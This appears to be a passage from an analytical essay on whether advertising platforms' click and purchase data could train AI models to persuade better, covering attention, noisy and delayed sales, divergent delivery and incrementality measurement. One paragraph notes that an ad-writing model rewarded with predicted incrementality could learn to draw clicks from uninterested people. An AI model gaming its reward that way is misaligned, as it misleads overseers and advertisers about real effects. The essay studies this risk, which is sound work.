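Hackenburg and colleagues published only 24 example transcripts. They can't share the rest under the policy of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that supported the comparison with expert humans, partly because other people could use transcripts labelled with their outcomes to train persuasive models.

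### Attention that researchers paid for

The policy conversations in that study lasted a median of 14 minutes, and participants were paid about £12 an hour. People only glance at an ad, having come to the platform for another reason. Comparing the two directly would confuse the persuader's skill with the amount of attention it received.

Some experiments separate these by also paying people to attend to short messages. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), some participants watched a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds and others talked with an AI, both in favour of letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees charged to state residents. The video raised support by 13.5 percentage points, and the conversations raised it by 20.3 points on average. In the levers study, a 200-word message from GPT-4.5 moved attitudes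 by 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them 3.6 points more than the message did.

In both cases, the short message had about two-thirds of the conversation's effect, although it took much less time. Conversation helps, but much of the large effect seen in laboratories is available to any message that people actually watch or read. On a platform, the average effect also depends on how many do:

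effect per person reached = P(pays attention) × effect on those who pay attention

Suppose an ad invites people to talk with an AI, 3% accept (about the click-through rate in AdLlama's test), and the conversation moves them by 13 points. The average shift among everyone who saw the ad is only about 0.4 points. Clicks mainly measure whether a message gets people's attention, while laboratory studies measure its effect on people who are already paying attention. A model trained on clicks would therefore learn a different skill from one trained on paid conversations, and persuading people outside the laboratory requires both skills.

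Payment may not explain all the attention participants gave. In the levers study, they could leave after two exchanges without losing their fee, but conversations lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes on average. But they had signed up for a study, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have long political discussions with an AI outside one.

Shopping is different, because the customer wants help and starts the conversation. Salvi and colleagues cite an estimate that 30% to 45% of American consumers already use generative AI to research and compare products. A company running a shopping assistant could observe the whole conversation and any purchase that followed, without paying for anyone's attention. It could also randomly vary which products the assistant promoted, as the eBook experiment did, combining most of the advantages of a laboratory with those of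 a platform.

The size of the laboratory effects weakens the claim that only a platform can obtain good evidence about behaviour, but it does not show that laboratories are ahead of platforms. The AI that beat the fundraisers had not been trained on donations and had only been given an instruction based on an earlier experiment.

Platforms still have an advantage in repeated contact and retraining. Most laboratory participants talk with a stranger about a given topic only once, while a platform can reach the same person for years. The levers study trained its reward model in a single round, so the model was never trained on people's responses to the replies it had selected. Repeating that data collection every week would cost about $10 million a year, which a large AI developer could afford. But a platform collects new responses every day in its normal business.

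## How much can be learned from purchases that are rare, noisy and late?

Few of the responses a platform collects each day are purchases. Many purchases happen days after the click, and the amounts people spend vary so much that chance can hide an ad's effect. Jiang and colleagues trained AdLlama on clicks for these reasons. If platforms cannot overcome these problems, the case that their data helps them persuade better depends mainly on clicks.

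### Twenty-five large experiments

Lewis and Rao (2015), in *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analysed 25 field experiments in which large American retailers and financial firms spent a total of $2.8 million on ads. Most of the experiments reached millions of customers, but the median confidence interval on the return on investment was still more than 100 percentage points wide. An advertiser that seemed to have broken even might have lost half its money or made a 50% profit.

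An earlier version of the paper, *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2013), works through a typical campaign. Over two weeks, spending at the shop averages $7 per person, with a standard deviation of $75, because most people buy nothing and a few spend a lot. The ads cost 14 cents per person. If half of each sale is profit, the ads must raise average spending by 35 cents, or 5%, to earn a 25% return.

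Across the experiments, the standard deviation of individual sales was typically about ten times the mean. By the sample-size rule, detecting a 5% rise in sales then takes

16 × 10² / 0.05² = 640,000 people in each group

and detecting a 1% rise takes 16 million. Only 10 of the 25 experiments were powerful enough to reliably detect that a break-even campaign had any effect at all. Only three could reliably distinguish a 50% return from no profit.

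Advertisers can reduce the noise somewhat. Lewis and Rao found that adjusting for people's earlier purchases removed up to 40% of the variance, which would cut the 640,000 to 384,000. Counting purchases instead of dollars would cut it to about 230,000, but would miss any increase in spending per order.

Comparing two messages is harder than finding out whether advertising works. If an ad raises sales by 5% and better wording makes it 10% more effective, the reworded ad raises sales by 5.5%. Detecting that difference of 0.5% of sales takes 64 million people per group. Lewis and Rao therefore expected advertisers to be able to tell two ads apart only when their performance differed very widely.

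A platform's ordinary records avoid much of this noise because they count only the purchases it matches to an ad, not everything people spend at the shop. As calculated earlier, about 1.6 million impressions per version are enough to detect a 10% difference in a purchase rate of 1 in 1,000. But matched purchases include some that people would have made anyway.

### Ranking messages slightly better than chance

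Lewis and Rao asked whether a single campaign paid for itself, which an advertiser needs to know before spending another $100,000. A system that learns from many campaigns can use much weaker evidence. It only needs to rank messages slightly better than chance, if it has many comparisons and their errors are random. AdLlama's reward model was useful even though it picked the recorded winner in only 57% of pairs.

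Suppose that one message produces higher total sales than another by a proportion d, and that n people see each. With sales as noisy as in these experiments, the chance that the better message also has the higher recorded sales is

P(correct winner) = Φ(d × √(n/2) / 10)

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations above its centre.

| People per message | Correct if sales differ by 5% | Correct if sales differ by 1% |
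|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 57% | 51% |
| 10,000 | 64% | 53% |
| 100,000 | 87% | 59% |
| 640,000 | 99.8% | 71% |

A comparison with 10,000 people per message is almost useless to the advertiser, but thousands of such comparisons could train a model. If many campaigns test the same idea, such as stating the price in the first sentence, the platform can average their results. Detecting a 1% average benefit takes 16 million people per version, which 160 campaigns with 100,000 people per version would supply, even if no single campaign showed a clear result.

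This works best if the idea helps every campaign equally. Lewis and Rao note that if ads differ considerably in their effects, results from one campaign are less useful for judging another. A platform can still learn in that case, but it needs more campaigns. Suppose that stating the price raises sales by 1% on average, but that the effect varies between campaigns with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, so it lowers sales in about four campaigns out of ten. The platform would then need about 350 campaigns instead of 160. One retailer could not run that many, but advertisers on Meta began 181,890 A/B tests in three months.

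However, more data does not remove errors that all go in the same direction. Divergent delivery can cause such errors. If a platform tends to show ads that state a price to people who were already 2% more likely to buy, averaging a million campaigns will only make the false 2% benefit look more certain.

Noisy scores also affect what people choose to test. *Rewarding Noise* (Kessler, 2026) argues that a company rewards its product teams for luck when it judges them by the raw results of their A/B tests. The remedy is to shrink each result towards what past experience suggests, using the reliability r from the earlier calculations. If messages' true effects on sales have a standard deviation of 1%, and 100,000 people see each message, r is only about 0.09. A message that seems to raise sales by 10% more than average should then get credit for 0.9%. After one part of Amazon began judging tests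 this way in 2024, its teams ran fewer but more precise tests, the true effects varied more, and the signal-to-noise ratio more than doubled.

AI-written ads make the shortage of data worse. *Exploratory creative pre-ranking* (2026) explains that advertisers can now produce versions of an ad at negligible cost, so each version gets only a few impressions in each audience segment. At one purchase per 1,000 impressions, a version shown ten times has a 99% chance of producing no purchases. The platform has to judge it largely from the performance of similar ads.

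### Fresh labels or complete ones

Gao and Yang (2022) report in *Multi-Head Online Learning for Delayed Feedback Modeling* that about 59% of conversions in data from Criteo, an advertising company, came within a day of the click. Another 21% came later in the first week, and 20% between then and day 30. The value of sales can take longer to become clear because one click may lead to several orders. In *Delayed Feedback Modeling for Post-Click Gross Merchandise Volume Prediction*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied clicks on Taobao that led to at least one purchase. Immediate purchases made up only about 40% of the value these clicks produced within seven days, and all purchases within the first day made up a little over 60%.

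A platform can train on recent clicks and wrongly label as failures many that will later lead to purchases, or it can wait for complete labels, which will describe last month's products, prices and shoppers. If 3% of clicks eventually lead to a purchase and the timing matches Criteo's, only about 1.8% will have done so within a day. A model trained on the one-day labels would underestimate the purchase rate by about 41%.

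Fresh data seem to matter more than complete data for predicting purchases. In *Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of updating a model on Taobao data. They measured how much each method closed the gap in ranking accuracy between a model that never updated and an ideal one that knew every outcome without delay. Daily updates with complete labels closed 47% of the gap. A simple method that updated continuously and added purchases as they arrived closed 64%, and their own method closed 77%. One reason fresh data help is that purchase rates change within a day, dropping sharply between midnight and 4 a.m.

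A model that writes ads has less need for such fresh labels, because the persuasiveness of a sentence probably doesn't change by the hour as the number of shoppers does. AdLlama learned from old ads and still increased clicks. Such a model could wait a month for complete purchase records, although some of what it learned would be out of date. Wang and colleagues, who built RELATE at Baidu, note that people respond less to a text after seeing it repeatedly, so a winning ad may have become less effective by the time all its sales are recorded.

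Waiting longer can also add noise when an advertiser counts everything people spend. Lewis and Rao show that including another week makes the estimate less reliable if the ad's effect in that week is less than half its average weekly effect so far. If an ad raises sales by 5% in the first week and 2% in the second, a third week is worth including only if the ad raises sales by at least about 1.75% that week. Advertisers therefore have a statistical reason to stop counting early, even if some effects last longer.

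### Estimating the purchases still to come

Early labels mislead most when some messages sell faster than others. This might happen if the shoe shop from the earlier example tried two ads, one announcing that a sale ends tonight and one explaining how the shoes protect the knees.

| Ad | Clicks leading to a purchase within a day | Within 30 days | Share of purchases that arrive within a day |
|---|---|---|---|
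| Sale ends tonight | 2.4% | 3.0% | 80% |
| Protects the knees | 1.8% | 3.6% | 50% |

The urgent ad is ahead by a third after a day, but the informative ad is ahead by a fifth after a month. A model trained on the one-day results would learn to write urgent ads.

Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *TWICE*, describe a system for predicting conversions at Kuaishou, a Chinese video company. It uses this relationship:

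short-window rate = long-window rate × share of conversions arrived by then

The informative ad has a purchase rate of 1.8% after one day, which is half its final rate of 3.6%. If the platform knows that half of the purchases arrive within a day, it can divide 1.8% by 0.5 to estimate the final rate without waiting a month.

The short-window conversion rate alone cannot show whether an ad has few buyers or slow ones, so TWICE estimates the 30-day conversion rate and the delay before conversion separately. One hour after each click, it checks whether a conversion has occurred and uses the result to update its prediction of the 30-day rate. Later conversions update only its estimate of the delay.

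The timing estimate also has to allow for changes in traffic. Suppose that half of all buyers order immediately and the other half order exactly a week later. Ads normally attract 100 eventual buyers a day, but a promotion a week ago raised that day's total to 300. Today's orders will consist of 50 from today's clicks and 150 from clicks a week ago, so it will look as if 75% of buyers wait a week. TWICE compares the orders from each day's clicks with the number of buyers expected from those clicks. The ratios here are 50/100 and 150/300, so it correctly estimates that half of buyers wait.

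Li and colleagues tested TWICE on 174 million clicks, 0.64% of which led to a conversion within 30 days. It closed 73% of the gap in ranking accuracy between a model trained on one-hour labels and one given the final labels. In an eight-day live test on 10% of traffic, it increased conversions by 2.061% and revenue by 1.858% compared with Kuaishou's existing model, which already corrected for delay. Li and colleagues counted the results only after every 30-day window had closed.

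TWICE might still rank the two shoe ads wrongly. It estimates timing for broad groups, based on information such as the industry, the device and the kind of conversion. If both ads belonged to the same group, TWICE would divide their one-day rates by the same share, and the urgent ad would still seem better. To correct the ranking, the platform would have to learn how wording affects timing or wait for the complete results.

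Gao and Yang's method comes closer to doing that. It trains separate models to predict conversions on day 1, on day 2, on days 3 to 7 and on days 8 to 30, then adds up their predictions. Each model trains only on clicks old enough for its window to have closed, so no label is wrong. Only the last model, which covers about a fifth of conversions, needs clicks that are a month old. If the models also took each ad's text as input, they could learn that some messages take longer to produce sales.

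### Using clicks to predict purchases

In *Entire Space Multi-Task Model*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2018) analysed a Taobao log with 8.95 billion impressions, 324 million clicks and 1.774 million purchases. The log contained one purchase per 5,045 impressions and 13 times as many products as purchases. A model that learned about each product only from that product's sales would have no data on most of them.

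The usual approach was to train a purchase model only on people who had clicked. This discarded 96% of the impressions, and people who click differ from people who don't. The Alibaba team instead built one network to predict clicks and another to predict purchases after a click, then multiplied their outputs, as in the shoe-shop auction.

Training compares two predictions with what happened after every impression. One is the chance of a click, and the other is the chance of a click followed by a purchase, which the model calculates by multiplying the chance of a click by the chance of a purchase after a click. The networks that predict these chances also share numerical descriptions of users and products. If people who click on running shoes also tend to click on sports watches, the model can use that pattern to predict purchases of watches that have hardly sold.

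Ma and colleagues measured how often the model ranked a random buyer above a random non-buyer, where guessing would give 50%. Among people who had clicked, the new method raised this from 66.0% to 68.6%. A version without the shared descriptions reached 68.3%, so most of the improvement came from training on all impressions. Every method they tried improved with more data, up to the full log, which supports the argument that platforms benefit from their volume of data. A few thousand tests were enough for a simple model to learn most of what it could from clicks on Upworthy headlines, but billions of impressions may still be too few for purchases.

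In *MTL-MHOL*, Tejera Vicente, Hagen and colleagues (2026) combined click data with Gao and Yang's separate time windows. On another set of Criteo data, their model's average penalty for poor predictions was 36.7% lower than the penalty for always predicting the average conversion rate. The reduction was 30.2% for the Alibaba method and 28.9% for an ordinary neural network that used neither clicks nor time windows.

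Most of this improvement came from getting the overall conversion rate right. When the researchers adjusted the ordinary network's average prediction, its figure also rose to 36.7%, though they consider this an optimistic estimate of what such an adjustment could achieve in practice. The time windows did little to improve the ranking of likely and unlikely buyers, while learning from clicks or page visits helped more. A platform needs accurate probabilities in an auction because it multiplies them by bids, but it needs only the right ranking to choose the better of two messages. If purchases follow both messages equally quickly, clicks may therefore help more with that choice than a correction for delay.

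But clicks can mislead a purchase model that relies heavily on them. If curiosity attracts clicks to a product that few people want, the model may overestimate its sales until enough purchase data accumulates. Platforms accept this risk because training on purchases alone can be worse. *Fine-Tuned LLM as a Complementary Predictor Improving Ads System* (2026) reports that when Pinterest tried using conversions directly to train the model that selects candidate ads, training was unstable because conversions were so sparse. The best results came from training on clicks, with longer visits given more weight.

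### Purchases that people return

A purchase can also turn into a failure after the platform has recorded it as a success. Luo and colleagues study net conversions, which are purchases that customers do not return for a refund:

net conversion rate = purchase rate × (1 − refund rate)

Suppose an exaggerated ad sells shoes to 4% of the people who click, but 30% of the buyers return them. An accurate ad sells to 3.5%, and 10% return them. The exaggerated ad gets more purchases, but after returns it has sold shoes to 2.8% of the people who clicked, compared with 3.15% for the accurate one. A model rewarded for purchases alone would learn to exaggerate. Refunds are valuable evidence about persuasion because they can show that buyers changed their minds, although some people return shoes just because they don't fit.

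Refunds add another delay. A late purchase changes a label from 0 to 1, and a later refund changes it back to 0. The Taobao team's public dataset contains 41.0 million clicks, 3.7 million purchases and 2.0 million refunds. Refunds are overrepresented because the team deliberately included extra users who often ask for them. In a simple test, a model that predicted net conversions directly overestimated them by 24%. Predicting purchases and refunds separately, then combining them as in the formula, reduced the error to 4%.

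### Purchases that the platform cannot see

Taobao can observe the click, the order and the refund because all three happen in its own app. Platforms such as Facebook often depend on reports from other companies' websites and apps, and privacy rules limit what they can do with those reports. Since 2021, Apple has required apps to ask for permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Its Safari browser blocks third-party cookies, small files that let advertising companies recognise the same person on different sites. European law also generally requires consent for this kind of tracking.

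If someone refuses, the platform still sees the impression and the click, but it may be unable to connect them to a purchase on the shop's website. The effect on the records resembles that of delay:

recorded rate = true rate × share of purchases that the platform can match

If 3% of clicks lead to purchases and the platform can match 60% of those purchases to clicks, it records a rate of 1.8%. Delayed purchases are eventually recorded, but unmatched ones stay missing, so the platform must estimate their number in some other way. A report of a campaign's total sales can help correct the average, but it does not show who bought or which text they had read.

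If a random 40% of purchases are missing, the platform needs two-thirds more impressions to detect the same proportional difference between messages. The comparison may be biased if the missing purchases are not random. For example, a message that appeals mainly to iPhone users could look less effective than it is because more of its sales go unmatched.

Missing links in the data can also rule out the best experiments. Lewis and Rao describe a large study at eBay of the company's ads on search engines. Search engines hid what people had searched for before they clicked on an unpaid result, so the researchers could not randomise individual users and had to compare regions. For one group of ads, the estimated effect on total sales was 0.44%, with a 95% interval from −0.77% to 1.66%, so even a study this large could not show whether those ads had increased sales.

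### Predicting who will buy and learning which words persuade

TWICE increased conversions at Kuaishou without changing the wording of any ad. Better predictions change which ads win the auctions and who sees them. The inputs in the Taobao team's public data are of little use for anything beyond matching ads to people. They are eight facts about the user, six about the product and eight about the context. Luo and colleagues' examples include age group, membership level, category and brand, but not the wording of the ad. A platform can use such data to get much better at finding willing buyers without learning anything about how to persuade people.

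Giving the model the text as well would not be enough, because wording makes little difference to the accuracy of its predictions. Suppose that, among people who click, 3.0% buy after reading one text and 3.3% buy after reading another. That 10% improvement would be very valuable to the advertiser, but knowing which text each person read would reduce the model's average penalty by only about 0.03%, compared with the 36.7% reduction that Tejera Vicente and colleagues achieved using Criteo's records. Training to predict purchases therefore rewards the model very little for learning which words work.

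Meta avoided this problem for clicks by comparing texts from the same ad. It could do the same for purchases, but the labels would be much noisier. Suppose each text has 2,000 impressions, and the better one's true click and purchase rates are 10% higher. With a click-through rate of about 3%, the better text would have more recorded clicks about 71% of the time. With one purchase per 1,000 impressions, it would rank first on purchases only about 54% of the time, if a coin toss settles ties.

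The information in such a comparison grows roughly with the square of how far its accuracy exceeds chance. Meta would need about 200 million pairs ranked by purchases, or 800 billion impressions, to learn as much as AdLlama's reward model learned from 7 million pairs ranked by clicks. A platform with billions of users might eventually collect that many, but only ads with competing texts would count, and the platform would have to be able to match sales to those ads.

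Baidu trained RELATE on predicted conversions, so it didn't need as many actual purchases. In live use, RELATE raised the share of impressions that led to both a click and a conversion, so its predictor had probably learned something useful about wording. But the whole gain could have come from extra clicks, without people who clicked being any more likely to buy than before.

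## Does a sale after an ad show that the ad persuaded anyone?

A platform can count a sale after an ad whether the ad changed what the buyer did or reached someone who was already going to buy. Ordinary records look the same in both cases.

Suppose a shop tests two ads for running shoes. Regular runners have a 4% chance of buying the shoes this week and everyone else has a 1% chance, whichever ad they see (the figures are invented). The platform predicts that ad A will appeal to runners, so runners make up 70% of the people who see ad A but only 30% of the people who see ad B.

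| Ad | Calculation | Recorded purchase rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 × 4% + 0.3 × 1% | 3.1% |
| B | 0.3 × 4% + 0.7 × 1% | 1.9% |

Ad A seems 63% better, although neither ad caused any purchases. A model trained on these records would learn to write the kind of text the platform shows to runners. A lift test would reveal the mistake, because ad A's control group would also buy at a rate of 3.1%.

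Even a much smaller difference between the audiences could distort the comparison. If click rates varied between the two types in the same way, increasing the share of runners from 50% to 56% would raise the overall click rate by about 7%, which is as large as AdLlama's gain.

### Customers eBay already had

Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015) measured what this mistake can cost in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, the eBay study that Lewis and Rao discuss. People who searched for "eBay" saw both the company's paid ad and a free link to the same website. In 2012 eBay stopped buying these ads on Yahoo and Microsoft's search engine, but kept them on Google for comparison. The free links picked up 99.5% of the clicks that eBay had been paying for.

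eBay then stopped advertising on other searches in a random selection of American regions. Its ordinary records, even after adjustment for time and region, implied a return on these ads of more than 1,600%. The experiment put the return at −63% (95% interval −124% to −3%), a loss of 63 cents on every dollar. The ads brought in some new and occasional customers, but most of the money went on frequent customers who would have come anyway. A little-known shop has fewer such customers, so its ads may well do better than eBay's.

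More sophisticated analysis of records does not reliably solve the problem. Rijo (2026), in *Facebook's own tests show standard ad measurement often off by 3x*, reports on 663 experiments that measured early steps towards a purchase. The median increase from advertising was 83% when estimated with machine learning, compared with 29% in the randomised experiments.

Misplaced credit can also distort a comparison between two texts shown to identical audiences. Platforms often credit an ad with a purchase only if the buyer clicked on the ad first, for example within the previous seven days. Suppose that 20 people in each of two groups will buy the shoes regardless. If ten of them click on text A first, but only five click on text B, the platform records ten sales for A and five for B, although neither text caused any of them. Rewarding recorded purchases therefore partly rewards clicks. Counting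 every purchase in each group avoids this problem, but it brings back the noise that makes total sales hard to learn from.

### Who saw each ad in Meta's tests

Meta's lift tests count every purchase reported to the platform, whether or not the buyer saw the ad. People in the control group go through the same auction as everyone else, but if the tested ad wins, the system removes it just before display and shows the runner-up. In an A/B test, by contrast, the platform chooses which members of each random group will see that group's ad, and it counts only the purchases it credits to the ad.

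For 3,204 lift tests and the 181,890 A/B tests described earlier, Burtch and colleagues checked how much these choices made the groups differ. They compared the people in each group on 86 characteristics. Fourteen were facts such as age, gender and number of friends, and the other 72 were numbers that Meta's ad system uses to summarise a person's interests and behaviour. They looked for differences of more than 0.2 standard deviations, a common threshold for a meaningful gap.

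| Tests | Differences above 0.2 standard deviations | Differences significant at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| Lift tests | 0.16% | 5% |
| All A/B tests | 22% | 25% |
| A/B tests with matching settings, aimed at conversions | 14.4% | 32% |
| A/B tests with matching settings, aimed at awareness | 5.07% | 18% |

Comparing 22% with 0.16% exaggerates the problem somewhat. Many advertisers chose different audiences, budgets or goals for their two versions, and the last two rows leave those tests out. The A/B tests were also much smaller on average, and in a test with fewer than about 200 people per version, a gap of 0.2 standard deviations could easily arise by chance. The last column accounts for test size. The lift tests show only the 5% expected from chance, so the higher figures for A/B tests are good evidence of divergent delivery.

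The imbalance between audiences was greater when advertisers wanted conversions. In those tests the platform looks for the people most likely to buy each product, whereas in an awareness campaign it tries to show the ad to as many people as possible. This makes it harder to learn what persuades people from A/B tests, because the tests that measure sales are also the ones in which the audiences differ most.

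Careful settings can remove most of the imbalance, but advertisers rarely use them. Of the 181,890 tests, only three aimed at awareness, had matching settings, compared single images and showed the ad to each person about once. None of the differences in those three exceeded the threshold. Burtch and colleagues searched two years of records and found 17 more such tests. They also examined one that a member of the team had designed for the purpose. In the 17, about 3% of the differences in Meta's 72 summary numbers still exceeded the threshold.

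The researchers defend divergent delivery as intentional and useful. Four of the five work for Meta, three of them as regular employees who own its shares, and the fifth also has a post at Amazon. They argue that an advertiser wants to know how each ad will perform with the audience the platform will find for it, and that an A/B test measures this combination. Their defence is reasonable if the advertiser cares about recorded results. But in the shoe example, the shop would correctly learn that more sales will continue to be recorded for ad A, while still paying for sales it would have made without advertising.

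### How the better ad can lose

In *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, Braun and Schwartz (2024) found that a recruitment campaign for the City of Detroit had divergent delivery, meaning that different ads were shown to different mixes of people. They tested 14 ads, which reached 96,150 people on Facebook and Instagram. Women made up 52.2% of the people who saw ads for domestic violence officers, which pictured mostly women, but only 47.4% of those who saw ads with a male patrol officer in the foreground. Changing the text from a rational appeal to an emotional one raised women's share only from 49.2% to 50.3%.

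A one-point shift in gender is unlikely to affect a test much, but in the British travel-ad experiments a few sentences shifted the share of men by eight points. The platform also selects people on information that advertisers cannot see, so an audience with the right balance of men and women may still be unbalanced in more important ways.

Withholding each ad from a random control group gives a valid estimate of that ad's incremental effect on the people it reached, but it doesn't solve this problem because different ads still reach different people. Braun and Schwartz illustrate this with an audience of "Poets" and "Quants" and two ads, one built on words and one on numbers. The effects are in arbitrary units.

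| Ad | Effect on Poets | Effect on Quants | Quants' share of people reached | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 12 | 31 | 42% | 20 |
| Numbers | 8 | 29 | 74% | 24 |

The words ad works better on both types of people, but the numbers ad wins the test because it reaches more Quants, who respond more strongly to either ad. If 57% of both audiences were Quants, the words ad would win by 23 to 20. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

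The reversal requires two ads with similar effects and two types of people who respond very differently. Rewordings of a single ad often have similar effects. Braun and Schwartz add that testing can make a reversal more likely. In an ordinary campaign the platform might soon drop the weaker ad, but in a test it has to keep showing that ad, so it tries to show it to the people most receptive to it.

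### The dispute over personality-targeted ads

This problem is central to a well-known dispute about persuasion on Facebook. In *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion*, Matz and colleagues (2017) reached more than 3.5 million people with ads written for particular personalities. They used the Facebook pages people had liked to find audiences likely to be, for example, extraverted or introverted. In one experiment, they showed each audience two beauty ads, one written for extraverts and one for introverts. Across the three experiments, ads that matched the audience's personality produced up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than ads that did not.

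In *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity*, Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018) objected that Facebook had not shown the ads to random members of each audience. Its system may have shown the matching ads to people who were more likely to buy. Matz and colleagues replied that this was highly unlikely to explain their results.

The study's design rules out the simplest version of the objection, that the extraverted ad merely reached keener shoppers everywhere. That would have improved the ad's results with both audiences, and the advantage would have cancelled out when the researchers compared matching with mismatching ads. But Facebook chose viewers separately for each combination of ad and audience. It could have found keen shoppers for the extraverted ad among extraverts and for the introverted ad among introverts, which would look exactly like successful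 psychological targeting.

Selection would have to be strong to produce the whole effect. In the example with two types of shoe buyer, raising the purchase rate from 2% to 3% would require doubling the runners' share of the audience, from one-third to two-thirds. A smaller shift could still account for part of the gain. The beauty campaign's estimate was also imprecise, because the campaign led to only 390 purchases. The published data on clicks and purchases are not enough to determine how much of the gain came from the ads' wording.

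### Choosing the text at random

A platform could avoid this uncertainty by deciding who will see an ad before choosing the text, and then picking the text at random. Since the same mix of people would see each version, the purchases they would have made anyway cancel out:

(sales with A − sales with no ad) − (sales with B − sales with no ad) = sales with A − sales with B

The platform could therefore find out which text sells more without withholding the ad from anyone, as long as it counted all sales and not just those that followed a click. Upworthy did something similar by showing each visitor a random headline. The result would measure the effect of the words, but only on the kind of people the platform had selected.

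Braun and Schwartz doubt that platforms will offer advertisers a test with balanced audiences. Such a test stops the platform from finding the best audience for each ad, which costs both the platform and the advertiser money. A platform training its own model to write ads has more reason to accept that cost, and would need to test on only part of its traffic. Alibaba, for example, set aside 5% of its traffic to test product titles. Divergent delivery is therefore a serious flaw in existing records, including the records of old ads used to train AdLlama's reward model, but it does not prevent platforms from collecting better ones.

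### Rewarding sales that would not have happened otherwise

Deciding whom to show an ad to is a different problem, because the platform has to know how much the ad changes each group's chance of buying. Suppose the shop now has an ad that raises runners' chance of buying from 4.0% to 4.1% and everyone else's from 1.0% to 1.5%. A system rewarded for every sale recorded after the ad will target runners, because they buy more often. If it were rewarded only for sales the ad caused, it would target everyone else and sell five times as many extra pairs per person reached, with the same ad.

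Advertisers need a lift test to measure incremental sales, but they are reluctant to run one for every campaign because the test withholds ads from some people, which can reduce sales. *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2023) proposes running lift tests on some campaigns and using the results to predict the incremental effects of others.

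PIE treats each campaign as one training example. The inputs include facts known in advance, such as industry and budget, and results the platform records afterwards, such as the click-through rate and the number of purchases that followed a click. The target is the campaign's incremental effect, measured by its lift test. The model learns, for instance, how much to discount recorded purchases in different kinds of campaigns.

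The April 2026 version of the paper uses 2,226 experiments on Meta's platforms. PIE's predictions explained 88% of the variation between campaigns in incremental conversions per dollar, compared with 19% for the usual practice of crediting a purchase to the last ad clicked within seven days. PIE was less accurate with fewer experiments, explaining 37% of the variation with 50 and 72% with 400.

The practical benefit was smaller than those percentages suggest. When Gordon and colleagues used each method to decide whether a campaign had been worth its cost, PIE disagreed with the lift test in 8% to 12% of cases, while last-click counting disagreed with it in 12% to 20%. PIE was also less accurate for advertisers and years missing from its training data. It explained 72% of the variation for new advertisers, and its accuracy fell by 21 percentage points when a year was missing. All three researchers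 have worked for Meta, and two now also work for Amazon, which uses a version of PIE in its advertising business.

PIE would make a poor reward for a model that writes ads. It predicts differences between whole campaigns, which vary in product, price and audience, and it could do that well without being able to tell which of two texts is better. It could also be easy to exploit. Gordon and colleagues explain that click-through rates can help predict incremental sales even if clicking does not cause any, because both may reflect how interested people are in the product. That is harmless for measurement, but a model rewarded with PIE's predictions could learn to attract clicks from people with no interest in buying, which would raise the predicted effect without raising sales. The platform would have to keep running lift tests on the new ads to correct the predictions.

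Meta independently developed a similar system, which it sells to advertisers as incremental attribution. According to AdExchanger's *Meta Hones Its AI-Based Campaign Steering For Brands That Share More Data*, Meta trained it on data from thousands of past campaigns, and advertisers can use it without setting up their own control group. In its *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2026), Meta said the latest version produced 24% more incremental conversions than its standard system. Seven months after launch, the product's annual revenue rate had reached several billion dollars. Google is moving in the same direction more cautiously, and its *Set up Conversion Lift based on users* says the company uses evidence of incremental effects to calibrate how it credits ads with conversions.

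Meta did not explain how it measured the 24%, but if the figure is right, it is a larger gain than any live test of a click-trained ad writer has shown. Training on incremental effects therefore works well enough to sell as a product, at least for delivering ads. Meta does not describe the product as rewriting ads, so the gain probably comes from showing them to people who are easier to influence.

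For most of the improvements it reports, Meta does not separate sales caused by ads from sales that would have happened anyway. In its *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Meta credited better models of users and better ad ranking with 8.3% more ad clicks and 15.7% more conversions on Facebook, but it did not say how many of those conversions the ads caused. It also announced that language models now help predict the best ad for each person, so progress in language models may be improving platforms' targeting more than their persuasive writing.

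### Reach as a form of power

Being better at choosing audiences than at changing minds does not make a platform harmless. Tappin (2025), in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, argues that researchers concentrate too much on how persuasive a message is and too little on how many people see it:

total influence = number of people reached × average effect on each

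Reach and persuasiveness both matter, but reach varies far more. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones. For example, by the earlier estimate from the Upworthy data, the best of 1,000 headlines would get only about 53% more clicks than the average headline, so an average headline shown to twice as many people would get more clicks.

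Hackenburg and colleagues make the same point about the AI that outperformed expert human persuaders. Unlike an advertising platform, which already has an audience, such an AI may never reach the people it is meant to persuade, because platforms control access through accounts and identity checks and may tighten those controls as AI becomes more capable.

On a platform, reach also depends partly on the message. In the auction described at the start, an ad with twice the predicted click-through rate can win with half the bid. A model trained on clicks could help an advertiser reach many more people for the same money, even if its ads were no better at changing anyone's mind. This weakens Tappin's contrast between exposure and persuasiveness, and is a further reason to take click training seriously.

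Changing who sees a message can change the outcome even when the message and the number of people reached stay the same. Suppose two parties have a million supporters each, and a reminder to vote raises turnout by one percentage point among those who see it. If half a million supporters of each party see the reminder, each party gains 5,000 votes and the margin does not change. If a million supporters of one party see it instead, that party gains 10,000 votes, although nobody has changed their mind.

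A platform could become very good at this by learning from clicks and purchases, particularly if it trained on the additional ones that its ads caused. But that skill depends on the platform's records about people and its control over what they see. Someone who obtained only the language model that writes its ads would not get those records or that control.

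## Does a reward for immediate action produce lasting changes of belief?

A reminder to vote only has to work until the polls close, but a lasting change of belief has to persist much longer. A platform's ordinary records usually end between a week and a month after the click, which is too early to show such a change.

The records also leave out what buyers believe. Suppose two ads for running shoes each sell to 3% of the people who click. One convinces readers that cushioned soles prevent knee injuries, and they go on believing it for years. The other offers a discount and changes nobody's beliefs. Both ads receive the same reward, and if the discount ad sold to 3.1%, training would favour it.

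A short window does no harm if every message fades at the same rate. For any message,

lasting effect = immediate effect × share that persists

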